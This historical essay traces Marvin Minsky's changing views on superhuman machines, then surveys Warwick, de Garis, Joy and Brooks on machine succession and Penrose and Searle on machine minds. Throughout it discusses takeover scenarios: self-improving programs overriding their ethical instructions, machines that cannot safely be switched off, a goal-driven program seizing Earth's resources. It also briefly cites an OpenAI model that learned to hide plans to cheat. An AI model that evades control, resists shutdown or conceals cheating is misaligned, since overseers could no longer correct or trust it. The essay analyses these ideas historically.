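While planning the essay, Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups. He was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel human lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. Minsky suspected that they secretly felt they did not deserve to live so long, and he worried that people so resigned to death might be dangerous. His scientist friends, by contrast, had enough unsolved problems to fill several centuries.

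These were informal polls, and Minsky didn't report how many people he asked or how he worded the question. His diagnosis is also unfair, because not wanting to outlive one's friends is a good reason. He took more seriously the objection that the old must die so that the young can clear away their worn-out ideas. He replied that if humans are approaching their intellectual limits, new generations won't get past them either. But a new generation can still drop a bad idea that its elders refused to give up, and a ruler who lived for five hundred years could hold on to one for centuries.

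The polls also weaken Minsky's case for dropping "us" and "them". If most people refuse the operations, those who accept will be a minority, and the two groups will soon have trouble talking to each other. To a listener who thought a million times faster, a five-second remark would seem to last about two months. Unlike Moravec, who planned a pension for the people who refused, Minsky did not say what would happen to them.

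Minsky thought the change would raise moral questions that no popular ethical system could cope with. He asked how many people there should be, of what kinds, and who should decide what our mind-children know. He complained that traditional ethics focuses on individuals, and wanted it also to consider the rights of "larger scale beings" such as cultures and sciences. He also imagined merging two people's minds into one. These are good questions, and a merged mind would be a hard case for any system that gives each person one vote. But he didn't work through an example to show where existing ethics fails, and the most pressing question in his essay, what the people who change owe to those who don't, is an old one about individuals.

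Minsky ended by arguing that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". This debt is a reason to avoid extinction, but it gives us little reason to become machines, since people who stayed biological and had children would also carry on that work.

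## Had Minsky always seen it that way?

In 1970 a magazine quoted Minsky as warning that computers might one day keep people as pets, though he denied quotations that the magazine had attributed to him. By 1994 he was calling such machines our children. What he wrote under his own name shows a smaller change than these two statements suggest.

### "And then stop"

Minsky's clearest early statement about machines overtaking people appeared in "Artificial Intelligence", his September 1966 article in *Scientific American*. He argued that a program could improve itself substantially if it had a model of its own workings and could recognise an improvement. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, although the programs of the time could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Once a program could improve itself, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

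Minsky thought it unreasonable to believe that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or that people could always compete with them. Whether or not people kept some control over the machines, "assuming that we would want to", he thought the presence of superior intellects would completely change what people do and hope for.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted this passage in *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, December 1968) without saying where Minsky had published it. The original can be identified from Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, a column of extracts from old issues. The column omits the sentence containing "and then stop", but its sentence about control matches Clarke's word for word.

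The argument against stopping is good but incomplete. If a program gets better by examining its own methods, nothing special happens when it reaches the level of a person, so there is no reason for progress to end exactly there. But improvements might become harder to find as the program becomes more complicated, and progress could then slow down anywhere, including a little below us. Minsky gave no date, and wrote that it was hard to say how close the threshold was.

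### What *Life* printed in 1970

The remark about pets comes from the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, a mass-market American weekly. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a visit to Shakey, the mobile robot at SRI, and interviews with researchers there and at MIT. Life (1970) advertised the article on its contents page as "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own".

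According to Darrach, Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within months, and a few months later have powers that nobody could calculate. Darrach checked this with other people in the field and reported that all of them expected such a machine, though many thought the timetable wishful and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

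Much of the rest of the article is about control. Darrach's account of the danger, which draws heavily on Minsky, runs as follows:

- People will let computers run the economy and national defence because computers are faster and cheaper.
- After that, nobody can safely switch them off. Minsky compared doing so to cutting off a country's food supply, and added that the Russians were only about three years behind.
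- Programmers could give a computer ethical instructions, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that overrode them, without any malice.
- Such a computer could also design a cleverer one, which could design a cleverer one still. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Darrach quotes Minsky as saying.

Minsky supposedly said that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He supposedly ended the argument with the remark about pets, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In context, this is a warning about what could happen if people put computers in charge too early, not a prediction that people will do so. Darrach wrote that Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before computers ran anything essential to society's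 survival.

The remark has changed in retelling. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has Minsky saying, in about 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". That version gives no source, dates the remark three years too early, adds a deadline and removes the original's only comfort, that computers might keep us as pets.

### Did he say it?

Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence against Darrach in an Open Philanthropy study of past AI forecasts. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, reported that AI researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Daniel Crevier, another historian, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the forecast of three to eight years as soon as he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made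 up".

Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, had spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the robot, which searches room after room, pushes a ramp into place, drives up it and knocks a block off a platform. Raphael said his group was changing computers during Darrach's whole visit and never demonstrated anything.

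Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without a witness. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot, if suitably equipped, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier judged that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

This is strong evidence that Darrach was unreliable, but it doesn't show that every quotation was false. Raphael could vouch for what happened at SRI but not for a conversation at MIT. Nobody seems to have the text of Minsky's rebuttal, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had kept a copy. Crevier's account and the 1997 interview concern the forecast of three to eight years. Only McCorduck's general description of the rebuttal covers the remark about pets, so it is unclear whether Minsky ever specifically denied it.

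The forecast also fits badly with other details in the article. Darrach reported that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary hadn't eaten her little lamb. Someone just starting on nursery rhymes would have to be very optimistic to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973. The forecast would also have been extreme among Minsky's colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

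On the other hand, Minsky liked to provoke people. Before the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 1993, one of his former associates asked Horgan not to take advantage of Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls the advice: "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." So Minsky may have said something like the line about pets as a joke, which Darrach printed as a solemn warning. This is only a guess, but it would explain both the denial and the remark's resemblance to things Minsky did write.

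The themes that *Life* attributed to Minsky are therefore believable where they also appear in his signed work. The exact wording is not reliable evidence of what he thought, and the timetable is the least reliable part.

### The expected date

Without the *Life* article, Minsky's forecasts still become much less definite over time.

| Year | Minsky's forecast | Period it implies | How he is known to have made it |
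|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | By 2016, when he died | Published remarks that Muehlhauser quotes |
| 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 | His own book |
| 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | Darrach's article; Minsky denied it |
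| 1981 | "Four to 400 years" | 1985 to 2381 | A press report in which he quotes John McCarthy |
| 1994 | No date | | His own essay |

The first two forecasts were bold but not reckless by the standards of the time. In 1961 Minsky also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Like McCarthy, he believed that progress required new ideas rather than faster computers. An idea might come next year or take a century, which is a good reason not to give a date, and by 1981 Minsky was mostly declining to give one.

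Minsky showed the same caution in other statements from the early 1980s. In Jeremy Bernstein's *New Yorker* profile of December 1981, Minsky recalled that as a student he had found genetics interesting and physics profound but solvable, while intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound". In 1982, according to *American Heritage*, he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Minsky's next date was the setting of *The Turing Option*, a 1992 thriller about an AI researcher that he wrote with the novelist Harry Harrison. He told Otto Laske in a 1991 interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With The Intangibles Of Humanness?*, that the story was set in 2023. Harrison did most of the plot and characters, while Minsky invented the brain science and the AI. The date suggests that by the early 1990s Minsky found a thirty-year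 timescale believable, though a year chosen for a novel is not a forecast.

Minsky described the difficulty differently in his 1994 essay, writing that human thought has many ingredients and that every machine built by then lacked dozens or hundreds of them.

In the 1997 interview, Minsky remembered having been cautious all along. He said his view at the time of the *Life* article was "realism", which he summed up with McCarthy's line about four to four hundred years. The earliest version Muehlhauser found from McCarthy dates from 1977, after the *Life* article, when McCarthy said five to 500 years and asked for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. That makes it less likely that Darrach's "three to eight" was a garbled version of the joke.

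Minsky told a similar story about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled director Stanley Kubrick asking him in the 1960s whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He said he answered that they would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. If he did say this, it was an excellent prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with his 1967 statement that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, since 2001 was 34 years away. In both recollections, the young Minsky is more cautious than he is in his book, so his memory is not a reliable guide to what he expected in 1970 either.

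Minsky's shift from "within a generation" to no date is well documented. The more dramatic story, that he expected human-level machines almost immediately and was proved wrong by 1978, depends on Darrach's account.

### The danger

Minsky expressed worry about control both before and after the *Life* article. In 1961 he foresaw an era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines, a line quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. The 1966 article left open whether people would keep control.

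His most detailed signed warning is an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's novella about hackers who confront a program that has grown beyond what its makers planned. Minsky wrote it in 1983, and it appeared with the story the next year. He argued that anyone who gives a machine a goal and lets it choose the means may discover too late that it has misunderstood the goal. He saw the greatest risk in programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. A small, careless design mistake could lead such a program to put its own goals ahead of ours, perhaps while trying to protect us from ourselves.

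This is close to the argument in *Life* about self-improving computers that override their instructions, which makes it more likely that Darrach had understood Minsky's general view, though not that he had quoted him accurately. It also came a decade before Moravec proposed built-in corporate laws and wanted to tune away "creative interpretations" of them.

In a later textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Minsky with an example of the same problem. A program told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. They don't date his example, so it can't show when he was most concerned.

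By comparison, the 1994 essay has only one sentence about danger, a warning about things that can reproduce themselves. Some of this difference comes from the occasion, since the earlier text was responding to a story about a runaway program, while the essay was about longer life, a more hopeful subject. From these two texts alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that Minsky wrote less about the danger, but not that he had stopped believing in it.

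He could joke about it. According to an obituary published by CBMM, an MIT research centre that studies brains and machines, a colleague once suggested testing intelligent machines in simulation before releasing them into the world. Minsky asked, "Oh, and we're the simulation?" and then said that it wasn't going very well.

The picture of a frightened Minsky rests entirely on Darrach. He reported in *Life* that Minsky had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again" that the field was entering very dangerous country, and that the officials didn't seem to understand. Nothing Minsky wrote under his own name in the 1960s is that urgent.

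### Being surpassed

Even in *Life*, Minsky is not unhappy about the machines' superiority. Darrach asked him whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living tissue. Minsky supposedly replied, "And why not?" and added that the brain is just a computer that "happens to be made out of meat". Darrach also has him hoping that computers would take over routine work and free billions of people to do much as they pleased. The article's most committed supporter of machine succession is the computer-memory expert Ross Quillian, who hoped that people and machines could work together but said that if he had to choose a side, his loyalty was to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

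The evidence of Minsky's attitude in the 1960s that appears under his own name is the aside "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found these words ominous and complained that hardly any study of computers had faced up to them. Minsky may only have been taking a scientist's care not to assume an answer. But someone horrified by the thought of losing control would be unlikely to leave open whether we would want to keep it.

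Minsky's research gave him a reason to be relaxed. *The Society of Mind* (1986), his main book on human thought, explains a mind as the work of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. In an interview about the book, available on organism.earth, he described the mind as "many hundreds of different kinds of computers" and people as the most complicated machines in the world. If he was right, a thinking machine is less foreign to us than it seems, because we are thinking machines too. That similarity does not make it friendly, though, just as wolves are a danger to sheep even though both are built on much the same plan.

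In *The Turing Option*, the hero is shot in the head, and a surgeon rebuilds his mind with the help of a computer implanted in his brain. Two years later, Minsky's essay recommended that people in general merge with machines in a similar way.

The clearest change was in how Minsky described the relationship between people and machines. In 1966 he called the machines "intellectually superior beings" with whom people could not hope to compete, and in 1994 he called them our "mind-children". Both statements appeared in *Scientific American* under his own name, so the evidence for this change doesn't depend on *Life*. He seems never to have explained the change, and he didn't need to withdraw his earlier view, because children can also become cleverer than their parents and escape their control.

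## Which roboticists expected machine succession and feared it?

The main examples are Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, and Hugo de Garis, an Australian who designed electronic "brains" in Japan and Belgium. They agreed with Moravec that machines would probably overtake people in the twenty-first century. They warned that this could be catastrophic, but went on building machines that learn. Bill Joy, who wrote the best-known warning, was a computer scientist, not a roboticist. Rodney Brooks of MIT doubted both the fears and the hopes about machine succession.

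### Warwick's argument from intelligence

In *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, Warwick (1997) asked whether robots would come to treat humans as humans treat animals, and called for a treaty to stop such machines from spreading. He summarized the argument in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an essay for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, so he concluded that people dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent, and that machines will dominate instead when they become more intelligent than people.

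He knew that intelligence needs some way to act. An intelligent network with no physical power could only run the banks, the stock exchange and trade. The danger would begin when a country gave such a network weapons. He imagined a defence system that responds to attacks automatically and is intelligent enough to decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has a similar system. The more intelligent system would win, with humans as pawns. Neither side could safely switch its machines off, since that would leave it open to attack. He expected people to end up as slaves, with "human farms and maybe even human pets".

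One of Warwick's own examples weakens his inference that more intelligent machines would rule people. He wrote that if someone had a thousand times normal brainpower, we could probably drop them into the Thames one night in concrete boots, and the threat would be over. The example suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make an individual dominant. Warwick's military scenario works because people have come to depend on the machines, and rivalry between armies explains that dependence better than a comparison with other animals does. Warwick also gives no reason in the essay why machines that outperformed people would want them as slaves.

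Warwick's evidence that machines could escape human direction came from the "seven dwarves", small wheeled robots with ultrasonic sensors. According to Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), they taught themselves to move around a pen and copied a leader that had already learned not to bump into walls. In 1998 one of them learned to drive around its pen in Reading, then trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same over the internet. Warwick called this a fairly simple demonstration, but he thought it mattered because it showed that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do".

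One machine passed a skill to another, which in Moravec's terms was a tiny case of cultural evolution without people. The robots had found their own way to do something their builders wanted, but they had not acquired aims of their own, and Warwick's forecast requires machines whose aims conflict with ours.

The forecast also had a very short timetable. The publisher said Warwick's robots had the brainpower of a wasp and would soon have a cat's, and that human intelligence was possible in ten years. Two years later, Warwick told Salon that computers would match human brains in 20 to 30 years, close to Moravec's date.

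### What other researchers replied

Warwick said it was "a complete load of rubbish" to think, as some computer scientists did, that people would always determine what machines do. In *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his next book for Times Higher Education, Sian Griffiths thought he hyped his claims, which had hurt his standing among more cautious colleagues.

Joanna Bryson, who had worked on a humanoid robot at MIT, and Philip Kime gave a more substantial answer to fears like Warwick's. In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), they argued that the real danger of AI, as with factories, advertising or weapons, is that the people who control it will misuse it through carelessness or malice. They rejected the hope that machines would carry on human culture after our species had gone, so their argument also counts against Moravec.

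Warwick could have accepted much of this, because the war he described begins with people carelessly giving missiles to a machine. But Bryson and Kime's argument holds only as long as somebody controls the system, and Warwick expected that nobody would control it after that.

Other robot builders were much less confident than Warwick. In a review that LaTorra (2000) posted to a mailing list as *"Robo sapiens" reviewed by Vernor Vinge*, the novelist Vinge discussed a book of interviews at dozens of robotics sites and found no consensus about what was possible. A recurring theme was that living creatures were still superior to machines in almost every way.

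### Joining them

Warwick's remedy was to become partly a machine. In August 1998 he had a glass capsule containing a transponder put under the skin of his arm. When sensors in his building detected it, doors opened, lights came on and his computer greeted him. It stayed in for nine days. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm so that his nervous system and a computer could exchange signals.

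He told Salon that it was "a race against time" to connect machine intelligence to the human brain. His first implant only let the building track where he was. The second connected to his nerves but didn't make him more intelligent. The slow pace of human thought would probably limit what more electrodes could do, as it would with the ones Minsky proposed.

Warwick seemed to accept that even successful implants would protect only the people who had them. He thought that linking a brain to a computer changes its owner's values and judgement. He also told Scientific American that people who refused implants would become "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. This is almost the outcome he had warned about in 1997, except that cyborgs (people who are part machine) would be in charge instead of robots.

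Warwick was still worried in 2012, when he told Imanol R.H. in the interview *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick* that he could see only a catastrophic scenario if intelligent machines acted apart from humans.

### De Garis and the gods

De Garis had a better argument than Warwick for expecting machines to turn against people. De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine far more intelligent than a person. He accepted that engineers could build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient. He was worried about machines clever enough to redesign themselves, and he reasoned as follows:

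1. Every mind has some top-level structures that nothing higher in the mind judges.
2. To improve those structures, an artilect would need a standard for what counts as better. Biology's only standard is survival, and an artilect may have no other.
3. Its changes would therefore be experiments, partly random, and the successful ones would stay.
4. People couldn't predict the effects, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs.
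5. So an artilect's "moral circuits" might change until it felt no sympathy for humans, whatever code its builders had given it.

Three years later, Moravec published much the same account of how the Exes' constitutions would evolve, but the prospect did not trouble him. An Ex's reluctance to alter its constitution partly answers step 2.

De Garis compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences of splitting the atom. He pointed out that an atomic bomb at least is "totally stupid". A ban on artilects would need something like a world government, and he doubted that one would exist in time. Without one, each military power would fear that its rival was building smarter soldiers. By 2001 he had come to expect those rivals to be the United States and China.

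Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects (artificial intellects), and "Terrans", who want to stop them. Cosmists might leave and build their machines on a distant planet, but the artilects could come back. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed that this scenario resembles Moravec's forecast, in which machines in space leave the Earth alone for a time.

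In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis predicted a war between Cosmists and Terrans. If the Cosmists insisted on building artilects, the Terrans would try to save the human species by killing the Cosmists, who would expect this and arm themselves. Wars, purges and genocides had killed about 200 million people in the twentieth century. He extended the trend to the late twenty-first century and estimated billions of deaths, or "gigadeath".

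The logic of pre-emption is reasonable, but the number isn't, because a trend drawn through a few very large wars can't predict the next one, and no war since 1945 has come near the Second World War. According to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissed the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". In a message quoted in Moss's *Re: Hugo de Garis* (2000), Anders Sandberg worried that de Garis might be making the conflict more likely by setting it up in advance in such a cartoonish way, but gave him credit for trying to think ahead.

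De Garis also rejected Warwick's remedy. In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, he called it naive to think people could avoid the conflict by becoming cyborgs, because they would not all convert at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of its thinking would still be human. To a Terran, she would have killed the child, and cyborgs would be more frightening than robots because they would be hard to recognise.

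### Why he went on building

De Garis's own machines were far more modest. He used "evolvable hardware", chips whose circuits a computer can rearrange. A program tries many arrangements, keeps those that perform best, varies them and tries again, as in natural selection. In *An artificial brain* (2001), de Garis and Michael Korkin described using this method to build a brain of 75 million artificial neurons for a robot kitten. Engineers often can't explain how a circuit evolved this way works, which may have made it easier for de Garis to imagine unpredictable artilects.

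To justify continuing his work, Hugo de Garis argued that human-level intelligence was decades away and that until then robots would clean houses, teach children and do dangerous work. He wanted people to have time to debate the question before they had to decide it. He also admitted that the idea of building something godlike filled him with "religious awe". He wrote that he was privately a Cosmist, although in public he raised the alarm as a Terran.

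De Garis's argument about timing conflicts with his forecast that commercial and military pressure would make the rise of artilects almost impossible to stop. If the forecast was right, thirty more years of useful robots would strengthen the industries that Terrans would later have to shut down, and his own work would make their choice harder.

De Garis defended his awe with a story about an alien that visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures. There will be no Einstein and no Beethoven. De Garis thought that most people would call this a tragedy, and that refusing to build artilects would be a similar one. But bacteria can't care about their future, and they still thrive among the creatures that evolved from them, whereas de Garis was prepared to risk the death of everyone.

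De Garis claimed that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. His only support was a calculation in which an asteroid-sized computer exceeds a brain's processing speed by an even larger factor. (His figures for the number of atoms and their switching speed multiply to 10⁵¹ operations a second, not the 10⁵⁵ he gives.) Speed is a strange measure of worth, since by Moravec's estimate a video-game graphics card already matches a brain, and nobody would trade a person's life for one.

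The Nazis had murdered de Garis's second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified by the thought that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", but he continued his work. *The Artilect War* came out as a book in 2005. According to the *Hugo de Garis* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he then received a grant of 3 million yuan to build China's first artificial brain, starting in 2008.

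He was still discussing the subject in 2026. At an event called Future Day, he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel debated whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept being the "number two" species (Lifeboat Foundation, *Ben Goertzel responds*). In an interview posted that June, he described himself as a former computer science professor who now works on broader questions about AI, cosmology and civilisation (Lifeboat Foundation, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, 2026).

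### Joy reads *Robot*

Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written software that much of the internet relied on, but he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He became worried in the autumn of 1998, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon merge with robots. At about the same time, he found Moravec's *Robot*.

Joy quoted at length a passage by Moravec that begins, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." The passage leads into a comparison with South America's marsupials. Joy called it "a textbook dystopia" but hardly disputed the forecast. Moravec welcomed the machines, while Joy used his description of human extinction as evidence that people should not build them.

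Joy also feared that robots, engineered germs and molecule-sized machines could copy themselves, a danger that doesn't depend on superior intelligence. One of them might become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought small groups would be able to make such things, because the work would require knowledge more than rare materials or large factories.

He also doubted that people could live on in machines. A robotic existence would probably be so unlike a human one, he wrote, that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He gave little argument for this beyond a suspicion that came from decades of trying to make software reliable, which had taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. This is a good reason to expect accidents, but it also means that engineers might fail to build a superintelligence.

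Joy's solution was "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. His best example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Joy did say that checking compliance would be difficult, especially for technologies that companies develop for profit. He wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take and to report colleagues who broke it.

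He applied the standard to himself, writing that he would be morally obliged to stop his work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. De Garis believed something close to that about his own work but continued it.

### Brooks and the 747 in the backyard

Brooks met Moravec at Stanford. In a passage from *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that Bortz quotes, Brooks called Moravec "a true eccentric" and a tremendous influence on his life. Brooks agreed with him that people are machines, and saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build a conscious machine. He also expected personal computers to exceed the brain's computing power within about 20 years.

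Brooks did not think computing power would be enough. Wired's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002), by Kurzweil, reports Brooks's objection that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software and had neglected hormones and the body. Brooks suspected that living things depend on some principle nobody had yet noticed, which he called "the juice". In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he said people might not be clever enough to build a robot human, just as no raccoon could build a robot raccoon. He thought moving a mind into a machine might be impossible for the next three or four hundred years.

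He answered this fear by arguing that people will build robots gradually over decades, keeping the features they like and putting controls on any "uppity" robots. He compared a lone genius building a monster to someone building a 747 in the backyard. He also expected people to put more and more technology into their own bodies, so that there would be no separate race of machines to take over.

Joy and Brooks disagreed about whether a small group could build dangerous machines. For AI, the evidence so far favours Brooks, who doubted it. The most capable systems come from companies with enormous data centres. But copying a finished system is much cheaper than creating one, so a small group may not need to build its own.

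Brooks's trust in gradual correction has held up less well. It depends on people noticing what they dislike in a machine and being able to remove it, and the OpenAI model that learned to hide its plans to cheat is a counterexample.

Warwick reviewed Brooks's book in "Now monkeys control robots" (*Times Higher Education*, 2002). He accepted its message that "Robots are out" and cyborgs are in, and complained mainly that Brooks had ignored implant research outside MIT. The two men therefore expected much the same merger of humans and machines, but Warwick saw it as an emergency measure, while Brooks saw it as a continuation of pacemakers and artificial ears.

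More recently, Brooks has concentrated on what robots can't do. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoids won't learn to use their hands well from videos of people working, because video doesn't capture touch.

### The premise that divides them

| Writer | Will machines surpass us? | Will they keep our values? | Will humans keep control? | Is there a duty to stop? | Could greater minds make up for losing humanity? |
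|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | At first | For a while | No | Yes |
| Warwick | Yes | No | Only by merging with them | A treaty | No |
| De Garis | Yes, vastly | Nobody can know | No | Not yet | Yes, in private |
| Joy | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Brooks | Perhaps | People will choose | Yes | No | Doesn't expect the loss |

Expectations about shared values don't cleanly separate the roboticists who feared succession from those who welcomed it. Moravec called the machines our children, while Warwick expected them to keep us as pets. Yet Moravec thought human values would fade among the machines in space, and he was still content. De Garis thought no one could know whether artilects would care about us, and privately he wanted them anyway. He and Moravec also agreed that human control would not last.

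The premise in the last column, that greater minds could make up for the loss of humanity, divides them better. If Warwick had believed it, he could have made the same forecast and welcomed it. Without it, Moravec's remark that humanity wouldn't last long would be as alarming as anything in Joy's essay. The premise would be unnecessary if machines were certain to protect people, but neither Moravec nor de Garis said they were.

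De Garis often asked audiences to vote after his public lectures on artilects and the war he predicted. He had expected about 10% to side with the Cosmists, but between 40% and 60% did. The votes are only rough evidence of wider opinion, because people who attend such lectures are not typical and some who voted for artilects may have doubted that the machines would kill anyone.

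## Could such machines be minds at all?

Anyone who thinks greater minds could make up for the loss of humanity assumes that the machines would have minds. If robots could talk, plan and design better robots but felt nothing, their succession would end consciousness on Earth, and nobody would be left to enjoy the more interesting stories that Moravec looked forward to.

Minsky dismissed this worry as belief in a magical spark. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, and the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn took it seriously, and Moravec answered all three during the 1990s.

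### Penrose's three futures

In his February 1990 review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, Penrose complained that Moravec took strong AI almost for granted. Strong AI is the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind, whether the computation runs on a brain, a computer or a system of cogs and wheels. Penrose thought a reasonable person could hold any of three positions, and each implies a different future.

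| Position | Could a computer do whatever a person can? | Would it be conscious? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | Machines overtake them much as Moravec forecast, though perhaps later |
| Searle's view | Yes, in principle | No | Machines that feel nothing take over |
| Penrose's own view | No | No | They go on supplying the guidance and motivation, with computers as tools |

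Searle holds that the brain is a physical system and presumably obeys equations that a good enough program could solve. Such a program could control a robot as a person would. But he thinks solving the equations would not produce awareness, pain or hope.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued at length that computers of the present sort could not even simulate a conscious brain. Some mathematical questions have definite answers that no single program can always find, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. If the laws of physics include something of this kind, and conscious thought uses it, then no such computer could imitate a conscious brain.

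Searle's view leads to the worst future, in which machines are good enough to replace us but are not conscious. Penrose called this future "dismal". It is the strongest reason in his review for dreading machine succession, but he did not hold Searle's view, and on his own view Moravec's forecast fails. He found it "somewhat disconcerting" that Moravec had not addressed Searle's view, since Searle had been promoting it for years.

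The moderator of an internet discussion group on nanotechnology wrote that Penrose had made a testable claim, because he would be wrong if engineers built machines that were smart enough. Alan Lovejoy, a contributor, replied that consciousness may not be testable, although behaviour is. By contrast, nothing a machine did could refute Searle, who already accepts that it might do anything we can.

Penrose wrote that computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", and his favourite example was mathematical insight. AI systems now do research-level mathematics, which counts strongly against his claim. Penrose could insist that they do so without *genuine* understanding, but he would then be conceding that computers can do the work, and he would lose his reason for expecting them to remain subservient. His view would be close to Searle's and would imply the same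 dismal future.

### The patient with the button

In *Mind Children*, Moravec tried to reassure readers that they could join the machines. In his scenario, a robot surgeon simulates a small part of a conscious patient's brain on a computer and gives the patient a button that switches between the simulation and the living tissue. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. This continues until the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body of their choice.

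Penrose found this horrific. He argued that people may not notice when a small part of their brain stops working, and that as the surgeon removes more, less of the patient remains to notice. Awareness could therefore fade away without the patient ever reporting it. The computer might carry on talking afterwards, but it would not be the patient.

This is a good objection to the button. The patient is the only judge of the experiment, and the surgeon is gradually replacing that patient's brain with a simulation. A faithful simulation would report that everything felt normal whether or not it felt anything, because the original brain would have reported the same. The button therefore tests whether the simulation sends the right signals, and Searle would grant that it does.

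But the objection doesn't show that awareness would fade. If it did, the patient would at some stage insist that colours looked as bright as ever while hardly seeing them. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, for instance after some strokes, but then part of the brain has stopped doing its job, whereas here every part's job is still being done. Penrose has to assume that what a person feels can change while everything the brain does stays the same, Moravec that it can't, and neither can use the operation to prove his assumption.

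Searle discussed a similar argument in April 1999, when he reviewed Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil pointed out that cochlear implants already do the work of part of the auditory system, and asked what would stop surgeons from replacing the rest of the brain in the same way. Searle replied that this changed the subject, because Kurzweil's main thesis was that we are software. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain that causes consciousness using some chemistry other than that of neurons. He denied only that running a program is enough to cause it.

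By that standard, Searle could accept some artificial brains but not Moravec's, because Moravec's patient ends up as a program on a general-purpose computer.

### Equal to a spider

Penrose also doubted that "human equivalence" was a sensible target. Moravec had rated the robots of the 1950s as a match for bacteria and those of the late 1980s as a match for spiders. Penrose said he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web. He argued that a general-purpose computer able to do everything a spider does could also do vastly more, such as scientific calculations, so it would have to be enormously superior to a spider before Moravec would call it equal.

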